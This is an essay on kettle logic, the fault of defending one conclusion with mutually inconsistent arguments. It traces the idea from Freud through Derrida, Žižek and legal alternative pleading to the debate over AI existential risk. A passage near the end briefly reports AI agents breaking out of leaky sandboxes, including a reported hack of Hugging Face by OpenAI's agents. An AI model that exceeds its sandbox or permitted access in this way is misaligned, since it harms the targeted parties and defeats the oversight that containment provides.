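# Kettle logic: defending one conclusion with inconsistent arguments

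## Freud's borrowed kettle and how it became a name for a fault

Kettle logic is the fault of defending one conclusion with arguments that cannot all be true. Writers later named it after a story that Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, told in print in 1900 and again in 1905. People now accuse each other of it in debates unrelated to psychoanalysis, including the one over whether advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity.

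In the story, a neighbour accuses a man of returning a borrowed kettle damaged. The man replies that he returned it undamaged, that it already had holes when he borrowed it, and that he never borrowed it at all.

Any of these replies would clear the man if it were true. The neighbour's accusation has three parts: the man borrowed the kettle, it was sound when he took it, and it was broken when he returned it. The accusation fails if any part is false, and the man denies all three. The bare denials are compatible, since someone who never borrowed a kettle never returned one broken either. But "I returned it undamaged" and "it had holes when I borrowed it" also admit the loan, so both contradict "I never borrowed it". The two replies that admit the loan could both be true if the man mended the kettle while he had it.

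Whether the borrower's replies contradict each other depends on their exact wording. *Kettle Argumentation*, an entry in a dictionary of argument from the French linguistics laboratory ICAR, includes an edited version of the defence in which they are consistent. The borrower says that the kettle was lent as a friendly favour, not a formal loan, that it was already leaking, and that he returned it in the same condition. If "borrowed" means "formally borrowed" and "undamaged" means "no worse than before", the replies can all be true, and the borrower is not to blame for the leak.

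### The dream of Irma's injection

Freud (1900), in *The Interpretation of Dreams*, used the story to close the analysis of one of his own dreams. In the summer of 1895 he had been treating a young widow, a friend of his family, whom he calls Irma. The treatment relieved her hysterical anxiety but left some of her bodily symptoms. Freud offered her a "solution", his account of what lay behind the symptoms, but she did not accept it, and they broke off for the holidays. A colleague, Otto, then visited her and told Freud she was better but not quite well, which Freud took as a reproach. That evening he wrote up her case, as though to justify himself to a senior colleague, Dr. M., and that night he dreamed about her.

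In the dream he meets Irma at a reception and tells her that if she still has pains, it is her own fault. He looks into her throat and finds a white patch and greyish scabs. Dr. M confirms an infection, and everyone present knows how it started: Otto gave her an injection, which was rash of him, and probably the syringe was dirty. Freud concluded that the dream fulfilled a wish, the wish to be innocent of Irma's illness. He then went through the explanations that cleared him:

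- Irma herself is to blame for the pains, because she refuses his solution.
- The pains are organic, so no psychological treatment could have cured them.
- They come from her widowhood, which Freud cannot change.
- Otto injected an unsuitable drug.
- The syringe was unclean, and Freud's own syringes never are.

The two explanations that conflict most clearly are Irma's refusal of Freud's solution and organic illness. If her pains have a bodily cause, accepting the solution would not have relieved them. Freud's theory also counted widowhood as a sexual cause of nervous illness, and if that caused the pains, there is no need to blame an infection. Freud wrote that the explanations do not agree and "even exclude one another".

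Freud's explanations for his patient's pain exclude one another only if each is supposed to account for all of it. Otherwise they can all be true, since a patient can have more than one thing wrong with her, an infection from a dirty needle is itself an organic illness, and a bad drug can come out of a bad syringe. To work as excuses, though, each has to account for all or nearly all of the pain, because Freud might still be responsible for the rest.

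This "whole plea" reminded Freud of the man with the kettle. "A complicated defence, but so much the better", he remarked, since a court that accepts any one of the three lines must acquit. He was right, and the method appeals because the man needs only one reply to succeed and cannot know beforehand which one the court will believe. A lawyer arguing in the alternative relies on the same fact, but offers a second defence in case the first fails without asserting both, whereas the man with the kettle asserts all three.

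### "And" where only "either-or" is possible

Freud returned to the story in *Jokes and Their Relation to the Unconscious* (1905), this time as an example of sophistry. A. has borrowed a copper kettle from B., who sues him because it now has a big hole in it. A.'s replies reverse the order of the earlier version, in which the man ends by denying the loan. Here he denies it first, then contradicts himself in his next reply.

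Just before this, Freud tells a story about a marriage broker. A young man objects that the proposed bride has a disagreeable mother, is no longer young, is no beauty and has little money, and the broker talks each objection away. When the young man adds that she has a hunchback, the broker asks whether she isn't allowed a single fault. His trick is to take each defect on its own and never add them up. Freud thought A. did the same by treating his replies in isolation when they belonged together. The cases differ because the bride's defects can all be real and count together against her, while A.'s replies can't all be true of the same kettle.

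Freud writes that A. "has put an 'and' where only an 'either-or' is possible." A statement joined by "and" is true only when every part of it is true. A.'s defences cannot all be true, so his statement is false whatever happened to the kettle. A statement joined by "or" is true when at least one part is, and one true defence would have been enough to acquit him.

Much later in the book Freud uses the story to make a point about the mind. When incompatible thoughts meet in waking life, they cancel each other out. In the unconscious, he held, this does not happen. Dreams contain no "either-or", only "a simultaneous juxtaposition". His example is Irma again, now with four excuses, because he has folded the drug and the syringe into one contaminated injection. In the dream they stood side by side as if nothing were wrong. To report them afterwards without talking nonsense, he had to change the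 dream's "and" into an "either-or". A. does in broad daylight what a dreamer does asleep, and Freud put the comic effect down to that. (He decided in the end that the story was comic rather than, strictly, a joke.)

Anyone can check that A.'s replies are inconsistent without accepting Freud's claim about the unconscious, which rests here on his reading of his own dream. ICAR offers a more ordinary reading, in which the dreamer is still preparing his case, like an accused person who hesitates between several strategies before settling on one. On that view, the Irma dream lists possible defences, and its logic is not peculiar.

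### Derrida on Plato

The term "kettle-logic" comes from the French philosopher Jacques Derrida, who used it in "Plato's Pharmacy", a long essay on Plato's attitude to writing. The essay centers on a myth in Plato's dialogue *Phaedrus*. The god Theuth presents his invention, writing, to the king of the gods as a *pharmakon*, a Greek word that can mean either a remedy or a poison. The king objects that writing will help people to be reminded of things but will do nothing for memory itself. Plato thus separates living memory from the reminders that stand in for it, such as notes, lists and archives.

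Derrida, in *Dissemination*, the book that contains the essay, restates Plato's position as three claims on the pattern of the kettle:

- Writing is external to living memory and inferior to it, so memory comes away undamaged.
- Writing harms memory by putting it to sleep.
- People turn to writing only because living memory is finite and had holes in it already, so writing has no effect on it.

The parallel with Freud's story is loose in one respect, because the borrower pleads innocence in every reply, while the claim that writing harms memory is an accusation. The claims about writing share the conclusion that it ranks below living memory. A defender of Plato might also object that writing can be external to memory and still damage it, just as crutches are external to the leg but weaken it if a person never puts them down. The claims contradict each other only if "external" means that writing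 cannot affect memory at all. Derrida relies on this stronger sense when he argues that purely external writing would leave memory intact.

Derrida introduces the label for a reader who would be content to point to the "logical contradiction", but his main aim is to explain why Plato needed both halves of it. Plato has to keep writing outside memory so that memory stays pure, and he has to let it get inside because otherwise there would be nothing to warn against. Derrida's explanation is that memory was never pure. It is finite and has to recall things that are no longer present, so it has always depended on the signs that Plato "dreams of" doing without.

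Plato uses the line between memory and reminders to divide the philosopher, who knows, from the sophist, the paid teacher who can recite without knowing. For Derrida, if that line cannot be drawn cleanly, the division between philosophy and sophistry is also in doubt. He sees the same double claim, that writing is merely external and yet a danger to what is inside, in Jean-Jacques Rousseau and in the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure. His argument starts from the inconsistency but goes well beyond what inconsistent claims could establish by themselves, so a reader can grant the inconsistency without accepting his account of memory. Derrida returned to the logic of the kettle in a later book on Freud and his heirs, *Resistances of Psychoanalysis*.

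### Žižek on the reasons for the Iraq war

The Slovenian philosopher Slavoj Žižek applied the story to politics in *Iraq: The Borrowed Kettle* (2004), his book about the American-led invasion of 2003. The publisher's summary, which appears in No Subject's *Iraq - The Borrowed Kettle*, lists the changing justifications for the war. The first was a link between Saddam Hussein's regime and al-Qaeda. The next was the regime's threat to the region, followed by a threat from weapons of mass destruction to everyone, especially Britain and the United States. When no significant weapons were found, the argument became that there were other good reasons to topple a tyrant even without them.

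Žižek had made the comparison a few days before the invasion, with a somewhat different list of reasons. *The Iraq War* (2003) gives the official reasons as follows: Saddam had ties to al-Qaeda and should be punished for the attacks of September 11; even if he had no such ties, his regime threatened the United States and its neighbours, and the Iraqis deserved liberation; and a new government in Baghdad would help to settle the conflict between Israelis and Palestinians. Žižek wrote that the problem was that there were "TOO MANY reasons". He thought the real motives were control of Iraqi oil, the assertion of American power and a sincere belief in exporting democracy.

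These official reasons are compatible with one another. One regime could have worked with al-Qaeda, hidden chemical weapons, menaced its neighbours and tortured its citizens, and its fall could also have helped the peace process. Some of the reasons were false, but that does not make them inconsistent. The phrase "even if" does not create a contradiction either, because an official who argues that the war is right even if there was no link to al-Qaeda sets the link aside without denying it. Josh Cohen made this objection in *Žižek on Iraq*, a 2005 review. He found the American excuses "weaselish, but not contradictory", and pointed out that they lack the mutual cancelling-out on which Freud's story depends.

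The summary in Publishers Weekly's *Iraq*, a 2004 review, describes pretexts replacing one another as each collapsed. That pattern can be good grounds for suspicion, because a government that keeps its policy while changing its reasons may never have acted on the reasons it gave. But those reasons could still all be true. Žižek also accused the war's opponents of "the same inconsistent logic" because they wanted more time for the weapons inspectors, called the war a grab for oil, predicted more terrorism and complained of the cost. Those objections are also compatible, since a war can be fought for oil, increase terrorism and be expensive.

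His argument was stronger in *The Iraqi MacGuffin*, an essay from the autumn of 2003. (A MacGuffin is Alfred Hitchcock's word for an empty pretext that starts a plot.) He observed that American officials scornfully refused to give the United Nations inspectors more time before the war, then asked for more time themselves to find the weapons afterwards. He also doubted that the Americans would have risked a ground assault if they had believed their own warnings about weapons ready for immediate use. These are real tensions between what officials said and what they did, but the stated reasons for the war are still consistent with one another.

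In Žižek's retelling, the man's excuses also confirm what he is trying to deny, which is that he returned the kettle broken. Shortt (2006), reviewing the book, takes its thesis to be that the leaders of the invasion revealed their guilt by denying it. Freud notes that the excuses contradict one another and that one of them would be enough to acquit the man, but he does not treat them as a confession.

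Some political cases do fit the name strictly. ICAR quotes one from the sinologist Simon Leys, about the Chinese writer Lao She, who was found dead in August 1966 after Red Guards had tortured him. According to Leys, Western admirers of Mao responded that Lao She had not killed himself and the story was a Taiwanese invention; that his suicide was perfectly explicable, given his bourgeois mentality; and that the whole affair was of no interest anyway. The first two claims contradict each other, but the same people needed both to keep Mao's regime out of trouble. The third contradicts neither, but it discourages anyone from re-examining them.

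### The strict sense of the term

From here on, this report uses "kettle logic" only in the strict sense of asserting together, for one conclusion, several arguments whose premises cannot all be true. The claims need not be mutually exclusive, which would mean that at most one of them could be true. Even in Freud's story, two of the man's claims could both be true if he had mended the kettle. Reasons that replace one another over time, as in Žižek's case, fall outside the definition unless the speaker still stands by the old ones and they conflict with the new. Reasons given by different people also fall outside it. ICAR notes that the simplest way to remove the contradiction is to have several allies voice the arguments separately, so that no single speaker is inconsistent.

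## When inconsistent defences are legitimate

Philosophers who study fallacies and lawyers who draft defences judge the man with the kettle differently. In a chapter of the handbook *Bad Arguments* (2018), Andy Wible calls kettle logic a fallacy because at least one of the man's reasons must be false.

Wible adds that the argument is nonetheless formally valid. An argument is valid when its premises can't all be true while its conclusion is false. Contradictory premises can never all be true, so any argument that uses them is valid. The same premises would also give a valid argument that the man broke the kettle, so validity doesn't support his defence. A listener wants a sound argument, which is a valid one with true premises, and an argument with contradictory premises can't be sound.

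ICAR's entry on the kettle, by the linguist Christian Plantin, sets a similar standard for everyday argument. Arguments for the same conclusion must also be consistent with one another. A speaker who gives three reasons invites the listener to combine them, but reasons that refute each other cannot jointly support the conclusion.

A lawyer could answer that each defence stands alone. "I never borrowed the kettle, so I owe you nothing" is a complete argument, and if the man never borrowed the kettle, it is sound whatever else he says. Plantin himself compares several arguments for one conclusion to a net, which can lose a link and still catch at least the biggest fish. ICAR matches the man's replies to stasis theory, the method in classical rhetoric for finding the points that can decide a case. A competent advocate preparing a defence would go through the same points.

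### "And" and "or"

The philosopher and the lawyer can both be right, because they join the man's replies with different words. As Freud noticed, joining the replies with "and" produces a statement that is false whatever happened. The replies can still be used in a proof by cases, an ordinary form of reasoning in mathematics, if they are joined with "or".

To prove that *n*² + *n* is even for every whole number *n*, for example, a mathematician considers two cases. If *n* is even, then *n*² is even, and the sum of two even numbers is even. If *n* is odd, then *n*² is odd, and the sum of two odd numbers is even. "*n* is even" and "*n* is odd" cannot both be true, but the proof is sound because it never asserts both.

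The man could argue in the same way. Either he never borrowed the kettle, or it already had a hole, or he returned it undamaged, and in each case he owes nothing. This version contains no contradiction, but it doesn't by itself show that he owes nothing. The mathematician's cases cover every possibility, since every whole number is even or odd, but the man's leave out the possibility that he borrowed a sound kettle and broke it, which is what the neighbour alleges. He still needs evidence that one of his three cases is true.

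An "even if" argument can also repair the defence. The man might say that he never borrowed the kettle, and that even if he had, he would not be to blame for the hole, because the neighbour's cousin saw it there a month before the supposed loan. He now asserts that there was no loan and that the hole is old, which can both be true.

People often leave out the "or" or the "even if" when they speak. Wible warns that outside Freud's story it is much harder to tell whether a speaker is claiming that all the reasons are true or whether some information is missing. A critic has to work out which it is before calling the argument a fallacy.

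### Pleading in the alternative

American courts allow inconsistent defences by rule. At the start of a lawsuit, each side sets out its claims and defences in documents called pleadings. Rule 8(d) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a party state claims or defences "alternatively or hypothetically", and the pleading is sufficient if any one of the alternatives is. A party may also state as many separate claims or defences as it has, "regardless of consistency". The Eleventh Circuit (2016) held in a two-page opinion that a federal trial court in Alabama was wrong to decide that a plaintiff could not plead in the alternative.

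The Illinois case *McCormick v. Kopmann* (1959), decided under a state law modelled on the federal rule, illustrates why courts allow inconsistent claims. Lewis McCormick died in 1956 when his car and Lorence Kopmann's truck collided. His widow sued Kopmann, alleging that he had driven across the centre line and that her husband had been driving with ordinary care, which she had to prove to win. In the alternative, she sued the owners of two taverns, alleging that they had sold her husband the alcohol that made him drunk and that his drunkenness caused the crash.

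Kopmann objected that the two accounts contradicted each other. The jury awarded the widow $15,500 against him and cleared the tavern owners, and he appealed. The appellate court agreed that the claims were mutually exclusive and that she could not collect on both. But it held that she could plead both, offer evidence for both and leave the jury to decide between them. She did not know which account was true, and the witness who could best have told her was dead. She could have sued Kopmann and the taverns separately, but she might then have lost to Kopmann because one jury thought her husband drunk, and to the taverns because another thought him sober.

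The Illinois law applies only to a party who is in doubt about the facts. In an earlier case, *Church v. Adler*, a woman claimed in one part of her complaint that her injuries would last for life and in another that she had recovered. The court told her to choose, because she must know which was true. The man with the kettle likewise knows whether he borrowed it. *A Broken Kettle of Fish* (Niemann, 2022) summarises an article in the *Illinois Bar Journal* by Jake Crabbs, who took his title from the kettle joke. Crabbs defends alternative pleading as useful and sometimes necessary, and argues that whether it is proper depends on whether the party lacks personal knowledge of the facts. If the borrower had died and his daughter had to answer the neighbour, she could properly plead all three defences, provided she had some evidence for each.

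In *Clarke v Marlborough Fine Art*, an English case from the early 2000s that Christa Band describes for Mondaq, the executor of the painter Francis Bacon claimed that Bacon's gallery had taken advantage of his trust in it. The executor then wanted to add that the gallery had stopped Bacon from leaving in 1978 by threatening him with trouble over his Swiss bank account and his taxes. The judge found that the two claims contradicted each other and refused to allow them as a single case, but he was willing to allow them as alternatives. English procedure requires someone to sign a statement that the facts in the claim are true. The judge held that the executor could honestly sign, because the signature would affirm only that one set of facts or the other was true.

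Rule 11 limits the freedom to plead inconsistently. Whoever signs a federal pleading certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its factual claims are supported by evidence or probably will be after further investigation. A lawyer therefore may not add a defence just because it would help the client, and a judge can penalise anyone who breaks the rule.

A further limit, judicial estoppel, applies once a party has won with one of its positions. The leading example is the U.S. Supreme Court's *New Hampshire v. Maine* (2001). A royal decree of 1740 had placed the two states' boundary along the Piscataqua at the "Middle of the River". During a dispute over lobster fishing in the 1970s, New Hampshire agreed that this meant the middle of the main shipping channel, and the Court accepted that reading. In 2000 New Hampshire sued for the whole river, arguing that the boundary ran along the Maine shore.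 The Court dismissed the suit because this position was clearly inconsistent with the earlier one, which the Court had accepted and New Hampshire had already benefited from.

The U.S. Supreme Court noted that a party's change of position poses little threat to the courts if the earlier position failed, because there is no risk of contradictory rulings. A party is therefore much freer to contradict an argument that lost than one that won. For example, a man who persuades one court that he never borrowed a kettle cannot then claim damages in another because the borrowed kettle scalded him.

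### Why a witness may not do the same

A party uses a pleading to tell the court and the other side what it will try to prove. Under Rule 11, a pleading generally does not have to be sworn. But a witness swears to tell the truth about what happened, and cannot truthfully swear to two accounts that contradict each other.

The U.S. Code's *False declarations before grand jury or court* lets prosecutors convict a person who knowingly makes irreconcilable statements under oath on a point that matters to the case. They need not prove which statement was false. The accused has a defence if he believed each statement when he made it. This protects a witness who honestly changes his mind, but it would not protect the man with the kettle, who gives all his answers at once.

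In *Mathews v. United States* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether a defendant could deny a crime and also claim entrapment, the defence that the government induced a crime the defendant was not already disposed to commit. Mathews worked for the Small Business Administration, a federal agency, and took a loan from the head of a company he dealt with. The lender was cooperating with the FBI. Mathews was charged with taking the money in return for an official act, and he testified that he had thought it was a personal loan from a friend. He also wanted the jury to consider entrapment, but the trial judge refused because he would not admit the crime.

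The Court ruled for Mathews. He could testify that he had no criminal intent, and his lawyer could argue that if the jury disagreed, it should ask whether the government had induced that intent. Neither would have to assert both claims. Justice Byron White dissented, and *Wilson v. State*, a 1991 Florida case on the same question, quotes his objection that a criminal trial "is not a game, or a sport" but a search for truth.

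Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the result, partly because he thought real inconsistency was "self-penalizing". In his example, few jurors would believe either story from a defendant who testifies both that he was never in the motel room where the drugs changed hands and that government agents pressed the drugs on him there.

### The arithmetic of exclusive reasons

The borrower's daughter, who was not there, can assign a probability to each of four possibilities: her father never borrowed the kettle, he borrowed it with a hole already in it, he borrowed it intact and returned it that way, or he borrowed it intact and broke it. Exactly one of these is true, so her probabilities must add up to 100%.

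She can't reasonably be 90% sure of each of the three defences, because at most one can be true and the total would be 270%. But she might give them 50%, 20% and 10%. She would then be 80% confident that her father owes nothing, with 20% left for the possibility that he broke the kettle. She can reasonably expect to win even though she thinks no single defence is more likely than not to be true.

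The support that two uncertain reasons give a conclusion depends on how the reasons are related. The chance that at least one is true equals the sum of their separate chances, minus the chance that both are true. The table shows two reasons, each with a 30% chance of being true, and either would be enough for the conclusion if true.

| Relation between the reasons | Chance that both are true | Chance that at least one is true |
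|---|---|---|
| Mutually exclusive | 0% | 60% |
| Independent | 9% | 51% |
| Wholly overlapping | 30% | 30% |

Two reasons overlap completely when they are true in exactly the same circumstances, so the second adds nothing to the first. Mutually exclusive reasons are the worst choice for a speaker who asserts both, because they cannot both be true. But a speaker who offers a hedged argument needs only one reason to be true, and mutually exclusive reasons are then the best choice because they never overlap.

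### Two costs of offering every defence

The probabilities of mutually exclusive defences can't add up to more than 100%, so evidence for one is evidence against the others. If one of two such defences is 90% likely, the other is at most 10% likely. Two independent defences, however, can both reach 90% as evidence comes in, and the chance that at least one is true is then 99%.

Evidence that supports some of the defences can weaken the case as a whole. Suppose the daughter finds a note in which her father thanks the neighbour for the loan but does not mention the kettle's condition. The note rules out her best defence, that he never borrowed it. The remaining possibilities had probabilities of 20%, 10% and 20%, which double to 40%, 20% and 40% so that they total 100%. Her confidence that he owes nothing falls from 80% to 60%, even though the note supports part of each of her other two defences.

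The McCormick trial had the same tension. Any evidence of drinking that the widow produced against the taverns could help Kopmann, whose lawyer read her own allegations of drunkenness to the jury. The appellate court seriously doubted that the lawyer should have been allowed to read them, since a person who pleads in the alternative admits only to being uncertain. But it also warned that proving one claim tends to undermine the other for the jury. Plantin points out that a weak argument can damage a strong one just by appearing beside it, especially at the end of a list, as in his example of a great hunter who has killed "two deer, three wild boars and a rabbit".

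Inconsistent defences can also damage the speaker's credibility. A denial is evidence of innocence only if an innocent person is more likely to make it than a guilty one. Suppose a neighbour thinks a borrower is equally likely to be innocent or guilty, and knows that 90% of innocent borrowers deny the damage but only 30% of guilty ones do. A denial should raise the neighbour's confidence in the borrower's innocence from 50% to 75%. If the borrower would deny everything whether he was innocent or guilty, his denial should leave that confidence at 50%.

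This does not make the defences false. The testimony of the cousin who saw the hole counts as much as it did before, but the speaker's own word no longer adds anything to it. Courts can tolerate this because they expect lawyers to raise every available defence, and they decide on the evidence rather than the speaker's word. In ordinary conversation, people often have little evidence besides the speaker's word.

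### How a contradiction can hide

The Western admirers of Mao who both denied and explained the writer Lao She's suicide softened the contradiction with connecting phrases. They introduced the explanation with "by the way" and the claim that the affair was of no interest with "anyway". ICAR observes that these phrases present what follows as an unnecessary addition, as though the denial had already settled the matter. A listener may therefore not compare the claims.

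"He did not kill himself, and even if he did, his bourgeois mentality would explain it" is callous but consistent. The defence becomes inconsistent if the speaker instead follows the denial with "By the way, his suicide is perfectly explicable", which sounds similar but takes for granted the suicide just denied.

The contradiction is even harder to spot when allies divide the claims among themselves. ICAR suggests that they speak at different times or to different audiences, or present the claims only as hypotheses that deserve serious investigation. One admirer of Mao could call the suicide a Taiwanese invention in a newspaper, and a month later another could explain at a public meeting why it happened. Someone who heard both might remember only that Mao's regime was not to blame.

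Allies can give different reasons without doing anything wrong, because people often agree on a conclusion while sincerely disagreeing about why it is true. Their disagreement becomes suspicious when they never argue about it. An admirer who really believed that Lao She had killed himself would have a reason to correct another admirer who called the suicide an invention. A person who repeats both claims with approval is using kettle logic, whoever made the claims first.

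### A short test

Three questions separate kettle logic from an honest defence:

1. **Is each claim asserted, or is it conditional?** Claims joined by "or" or introduced by "even if" may exclude one another. If the wording is unclear, the fair course is to ask the speaker which was meant.
2. **Do the confidences fit together?** Levels of confidence in mutually exclusive claims cannot add up to more than 100%. A speaker who is nearly certain of one has to regard the others as unlikely.
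3. **Does the speaker give up a defence once someone refutes it?** The daughter who finds her father's note drops the claim that he never borrowed the kettle, and she becomes less sure that he owes nothing. A speaker who moves on to the next defence with undiminished confidence, or brings the refuted one back in front of a new audience, was probably not relying on any of them.

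## The charge that dismissals of AI risk contradict one another

AI risk here means the risk that advanced AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity, and a skeptic is someone who thinks this risk is absent, very small or not worth acting on. Some skeptics say machines of human-level ability are out of reach. Others say such machines are close but will be easy to control. Either claim would remove much of the reason to worry, but the two contradict each other, so a person who asserted both would be using kettle logic.

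People who say that dismissals of AI risk contradict one another generally don't use the term "kettle logic". The physicist Max Tegmark, who has campaigned for a pause in AI development, told the Canadian outlet The Hub in 2023 that he had not expected so much "denialism". He described skeptics who have no idea how soon superhuman AI will arrive but are sure that it is far away. A reader commenting on *Munk AI debate*, a 2023 post by Steven Byrnes, complained about technologists who expect human-level AI to revolutionise the world but deny that it could be correspondingly dangerous.

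Tegmark's complaint describes a real inconsistency, if anyone holds the views he describes. Someone who has no idea whether superhuman AI will take three years or fifty can't be sure that it won't take three. The reader's complaint is weaker, because a technology can be both powerful and safe in practice, as passenger jets are. The technologist needs a reason to expect the same of AI, but he doesn't contradict himself by expecting it.

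### Which dismissals exclude each other

*Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments*, a forum post, sorts the reasons for not worrying about superintelligence, or AI far more capable than any human, into five classes:

- It is not going to happen, or not for a very long time.
- It will not be able to take over or destroy the world.
- It will not want to.
- People will solve the danger in time.
- An AI takeover would be a good thing.

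The post presents each position as a complete refutation that takes the rest of the case for worry as given. Someone who says superintelligence could not overpower humanity therefore grants, for the sake of argument, that it will exist. Read this way, the positions form a chain of "even if" arguments that one person can hold without contradiction: superintelligence will not come, even if it does it could not take over, and even if it could it would not want to.

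Particular positions within the classes do clash, as some pairs from the post show.

| One dismissal | Another dismissal | Can both be true? |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence is impossible | It will come, but in the very distant future | No |
| Intelligence is not a meaningful concept | Intelligence has a ceiling near the human level | No, since a ceiling needs something to limit |
| Every superintelligence will lack goals | Superintelligence will leave Earth to pursue its goals | No |
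| Civilization will collapse before superintelligence arrives | People who predict an apocalypse are usually wrong | Yes, but the second is a reason to doubt the first |
| Superintelligence could not defeat humanity | It would not want to | Yes |
| Superintelligence is fairly far off | People could solve the danger fairly quickly | Yes |

The conflicting pairs each come from a single class, where the positions are rival explanations of the same thing. Dismissals from different classes are usually compatible. The familiar pairing of "out of reach" with "close but easy to control" is an exception because of the word "close". A skeptic can consistently say that human-level AI is out of reach and would be easy to control if it were built.

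Another common dismissal is that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI is already doing. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) treats this "Distraction Argument" as one of three that recur in the popular media. It is compatible with every position in the table, but it can't justify dismissing the risk by itself because, as Byrnes points out, it assumes that the risk is tiny. If AI had a more than 10% chance of causing human extinction within 50 years, as he believes, the subject would deserve attention even if it drew some away from other serious problems.

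### Two skeptics on one team

On 22 June 2023 the Munk Debates, a Canadian public debate series, held a debate on the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Tegmark and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio spoke for it. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognition at the Santa Fe Institute, spoke against it.

LeCun told The Hub before the debate that making AI safe was an engineering problem, like making turbojets safe. He said nobody could have made turbojets safe in 1930, and nobody could yet make human-level AI safe, because nobody had invented the right kind of system. Engineers would work up to it gradually, first testing weaker machines in a sandbox, a closed environment for testing software, where they could turn the machines off. He had an idea for a design that might be safe, but he hadn't built it and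 didn't know whether it worked. If safety turned out to be impossible, he said, people would not build the machines.

LeCun's reasons are consistent because each applies if the one before it fails. His argument therefore depends mostly on his claim that people would stop. He supported that claim with the example of nuclear-powered cars and rockets, which engineers considered in the 1950s and then gave up as too dangerous.

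Mitchell thought the machines were a long way off. In her own interview with The Hub, she said current systems have no desires, and that training on language alone cannot give them the knowledge people gain from having bodies and acting in the world. She expected AI to spread disinformation, magnify biases and perhaps disrupt economies, but she did not consider these harms existential, partly because societies have many layers of protection against sudden shocks. She declined to guess what AI would be like in 500 years.

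By Byrnes's account, LeCun thought that human-level AI might come in 5 to 20 years, possibly from his own research programme but not from the large language models behind products like ChatGPT. Mitchell thought that LeCun's programme would fail too, and that AI capable of threatening humanity would not come in the foreseeable future. The figure of 5 to 20 years is Byrnes's paraphrase. In a table of the speakers' views, Karl von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, attributes that range to Bengio and reports LeCun as saying only that superintelligence is possible but still lacks important elements. But Bengio told The Hub that LeCun was among the experts who thought AI smarter than people could come in a few years.

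Whether the two skeptics contradicted each other depends on what "foreseeable" means. Mitchell didn't say how many years she meant. If she meant the next five, LeCun could agree with her, but if she meant the next thirty, they can't both have been right. Byrnes argues that thirty years is well within the foreseeable future, since people plan for climate change, city building and their own retirement at least that far ahead.

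Two speakers on the same side of a debate do not have to give consistent arguments. The motion would fail if either LeCun or Mitchell was right, and neither had to believe the other's argument. But each gave the audience an expert's reason to doubt the other. LeCun disputed Mitchell's claim that human-level AI was remote, and Mitchell disputed the research programme on which LeCun based much of his optimism. If LeCun was right about the timing and Mitchell was right about LeCun's programme, human-level AI would arrive within a couple of decades by some other route, without the safe design LeCun was counting on, which is close to what Bengio and Tegmark feared.

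LeCun's view was also closer to his opponents' than the motion made it look. Byrnes compares the difference to two views of fire in a city. An outsider may say that fires are not much of a threat because they rarely spread through cities, while the fire chief treats them as very serious because the chief's work stops them spreading. LeCun denied the threat because he expected people to deal with it, while Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to acknowledge the threat so that they would deal with it.

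### The vote

Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds. The voting system broke down, so the organisers collected the second vote by email. An early count put support at 61%. The final tally, which a reader added under von Wendt's post, was 64% to 36%. The official page, Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), records a win for LeCun and Mitchell on a swing of three points.

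According to a notice from Munk Debates (2023), only 3% of the audience changed their opinions. The totals can't show this, because people who switched in opposite directions cancel out. It is also unclear how many of those who voted beforehand replied to the email, so differences in who answered could easily have produced a shift this small.

Von Wendt, who sided with Bengio and Tegmark, suspected that the skeptics' disagreement had helped them. Mitchell dismissed the whole idea as science fiction, which may have made LeCun look moderate. Von Wendt called this highly speculative, but recommended that his own side also try a mix of views, for example by pairing Bengio with someone more extreme. A listener could reasonably settle on LeCun's view as the sensible middle, but it would be inconsistent to be fully persuaded both that advanced AI was not coming and that LeCun was about to build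 it safely.

### LeCun and Mitchell in 2026

LeCun has since left Meta and founded the company AMI Labs. Digital Watch's *Fireside Conversation* (2026) records him saying at a summit in India in February 2026 that AI would surpass human intelligence in all domains at some point, "maybe in the lifetime of some people here, possibly not in mine". That sounds further away than 5 to 20 years, though it doesn't rule out the earlier range.

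In October, LeCun told Forlini (2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*) that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. Nor was he worried about a recent string of incidents in which AI systems had gone out of bounds. In one, in July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. LeCun said the agents had done what people asked of them and their sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". He called the incidents totally preventable.

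This is consistent with what he said in 2023, but it weakens the case he made then. He had told The Hub that people would not end up with dangerous machines just because they were careless, and his main example of a precaution was the sandbox. Now he was blaming carelessness and bad sandboxes. Even if competent people could have prevented the accident, his reassurance holds only if they actually prevent such accidents. In his favour, a break-in at a company is far less serious than extinction, and aircraft engineers also learned a good deal from crashes.

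Later that month, at a press event in Seoul, LeCun gave as reasons for calm that current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity and that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets, as Park (2026) reported in the Korean article *Yann LeCun: "AI rule over humanity is science fiction"*. These claims are compatible because the first is about present systems and the second is about how to build later ones. He also said that developers can fine-tune large language models so that they don't give dangerous answers. In 2023 he had called such models "intrinsically unsafe". He may have changed his mind, or he may think that a model can avoid dangerous answers and still be unsafe in other ways. His statements would be kettle logic only if he still held the 2023 view in a sense that contradicts the new one.

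Mitchell's position has changed less. In an interview with Riley (2026), *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, published in March, she said that science fiction had primed people to take extreme scenarios more seriously than perhaps they should. She was surprised at how fast AI had taken off, and she thought the wide disagreement about timelines and risks showed how uncertain they were. She also agreed with LeCun that an intelligent system needs something like a "world model", an internal picture of how the world works that lets it deal with new situations, and she doubted that language models had this capacity yet. She can agree with him on this without believing that he will succeed in building such a model. Still, because LeCun now sounds less sure that it will arrive early and Mitchell stresses uncertainty, it is harder to present their views as contradictory than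 it was in 2023.

### "It does not work" and "it is dangerous"

Critics who call AI both a failure and a menace are also suspected of contradicting themselves. The journalist Casey Newton attributed these views to separate camps in Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* in December 2024. One camp, mostly outside the industry, held that AI "is fake and sucks". Its members argued that language models don't understand concepts, that making them bigger was bringing smaller and smaller gains, and that the companies would probably never earn back their money. The other camp, which Newton sided with, was mostly people who work on AI, and held that it was real and dangerous.

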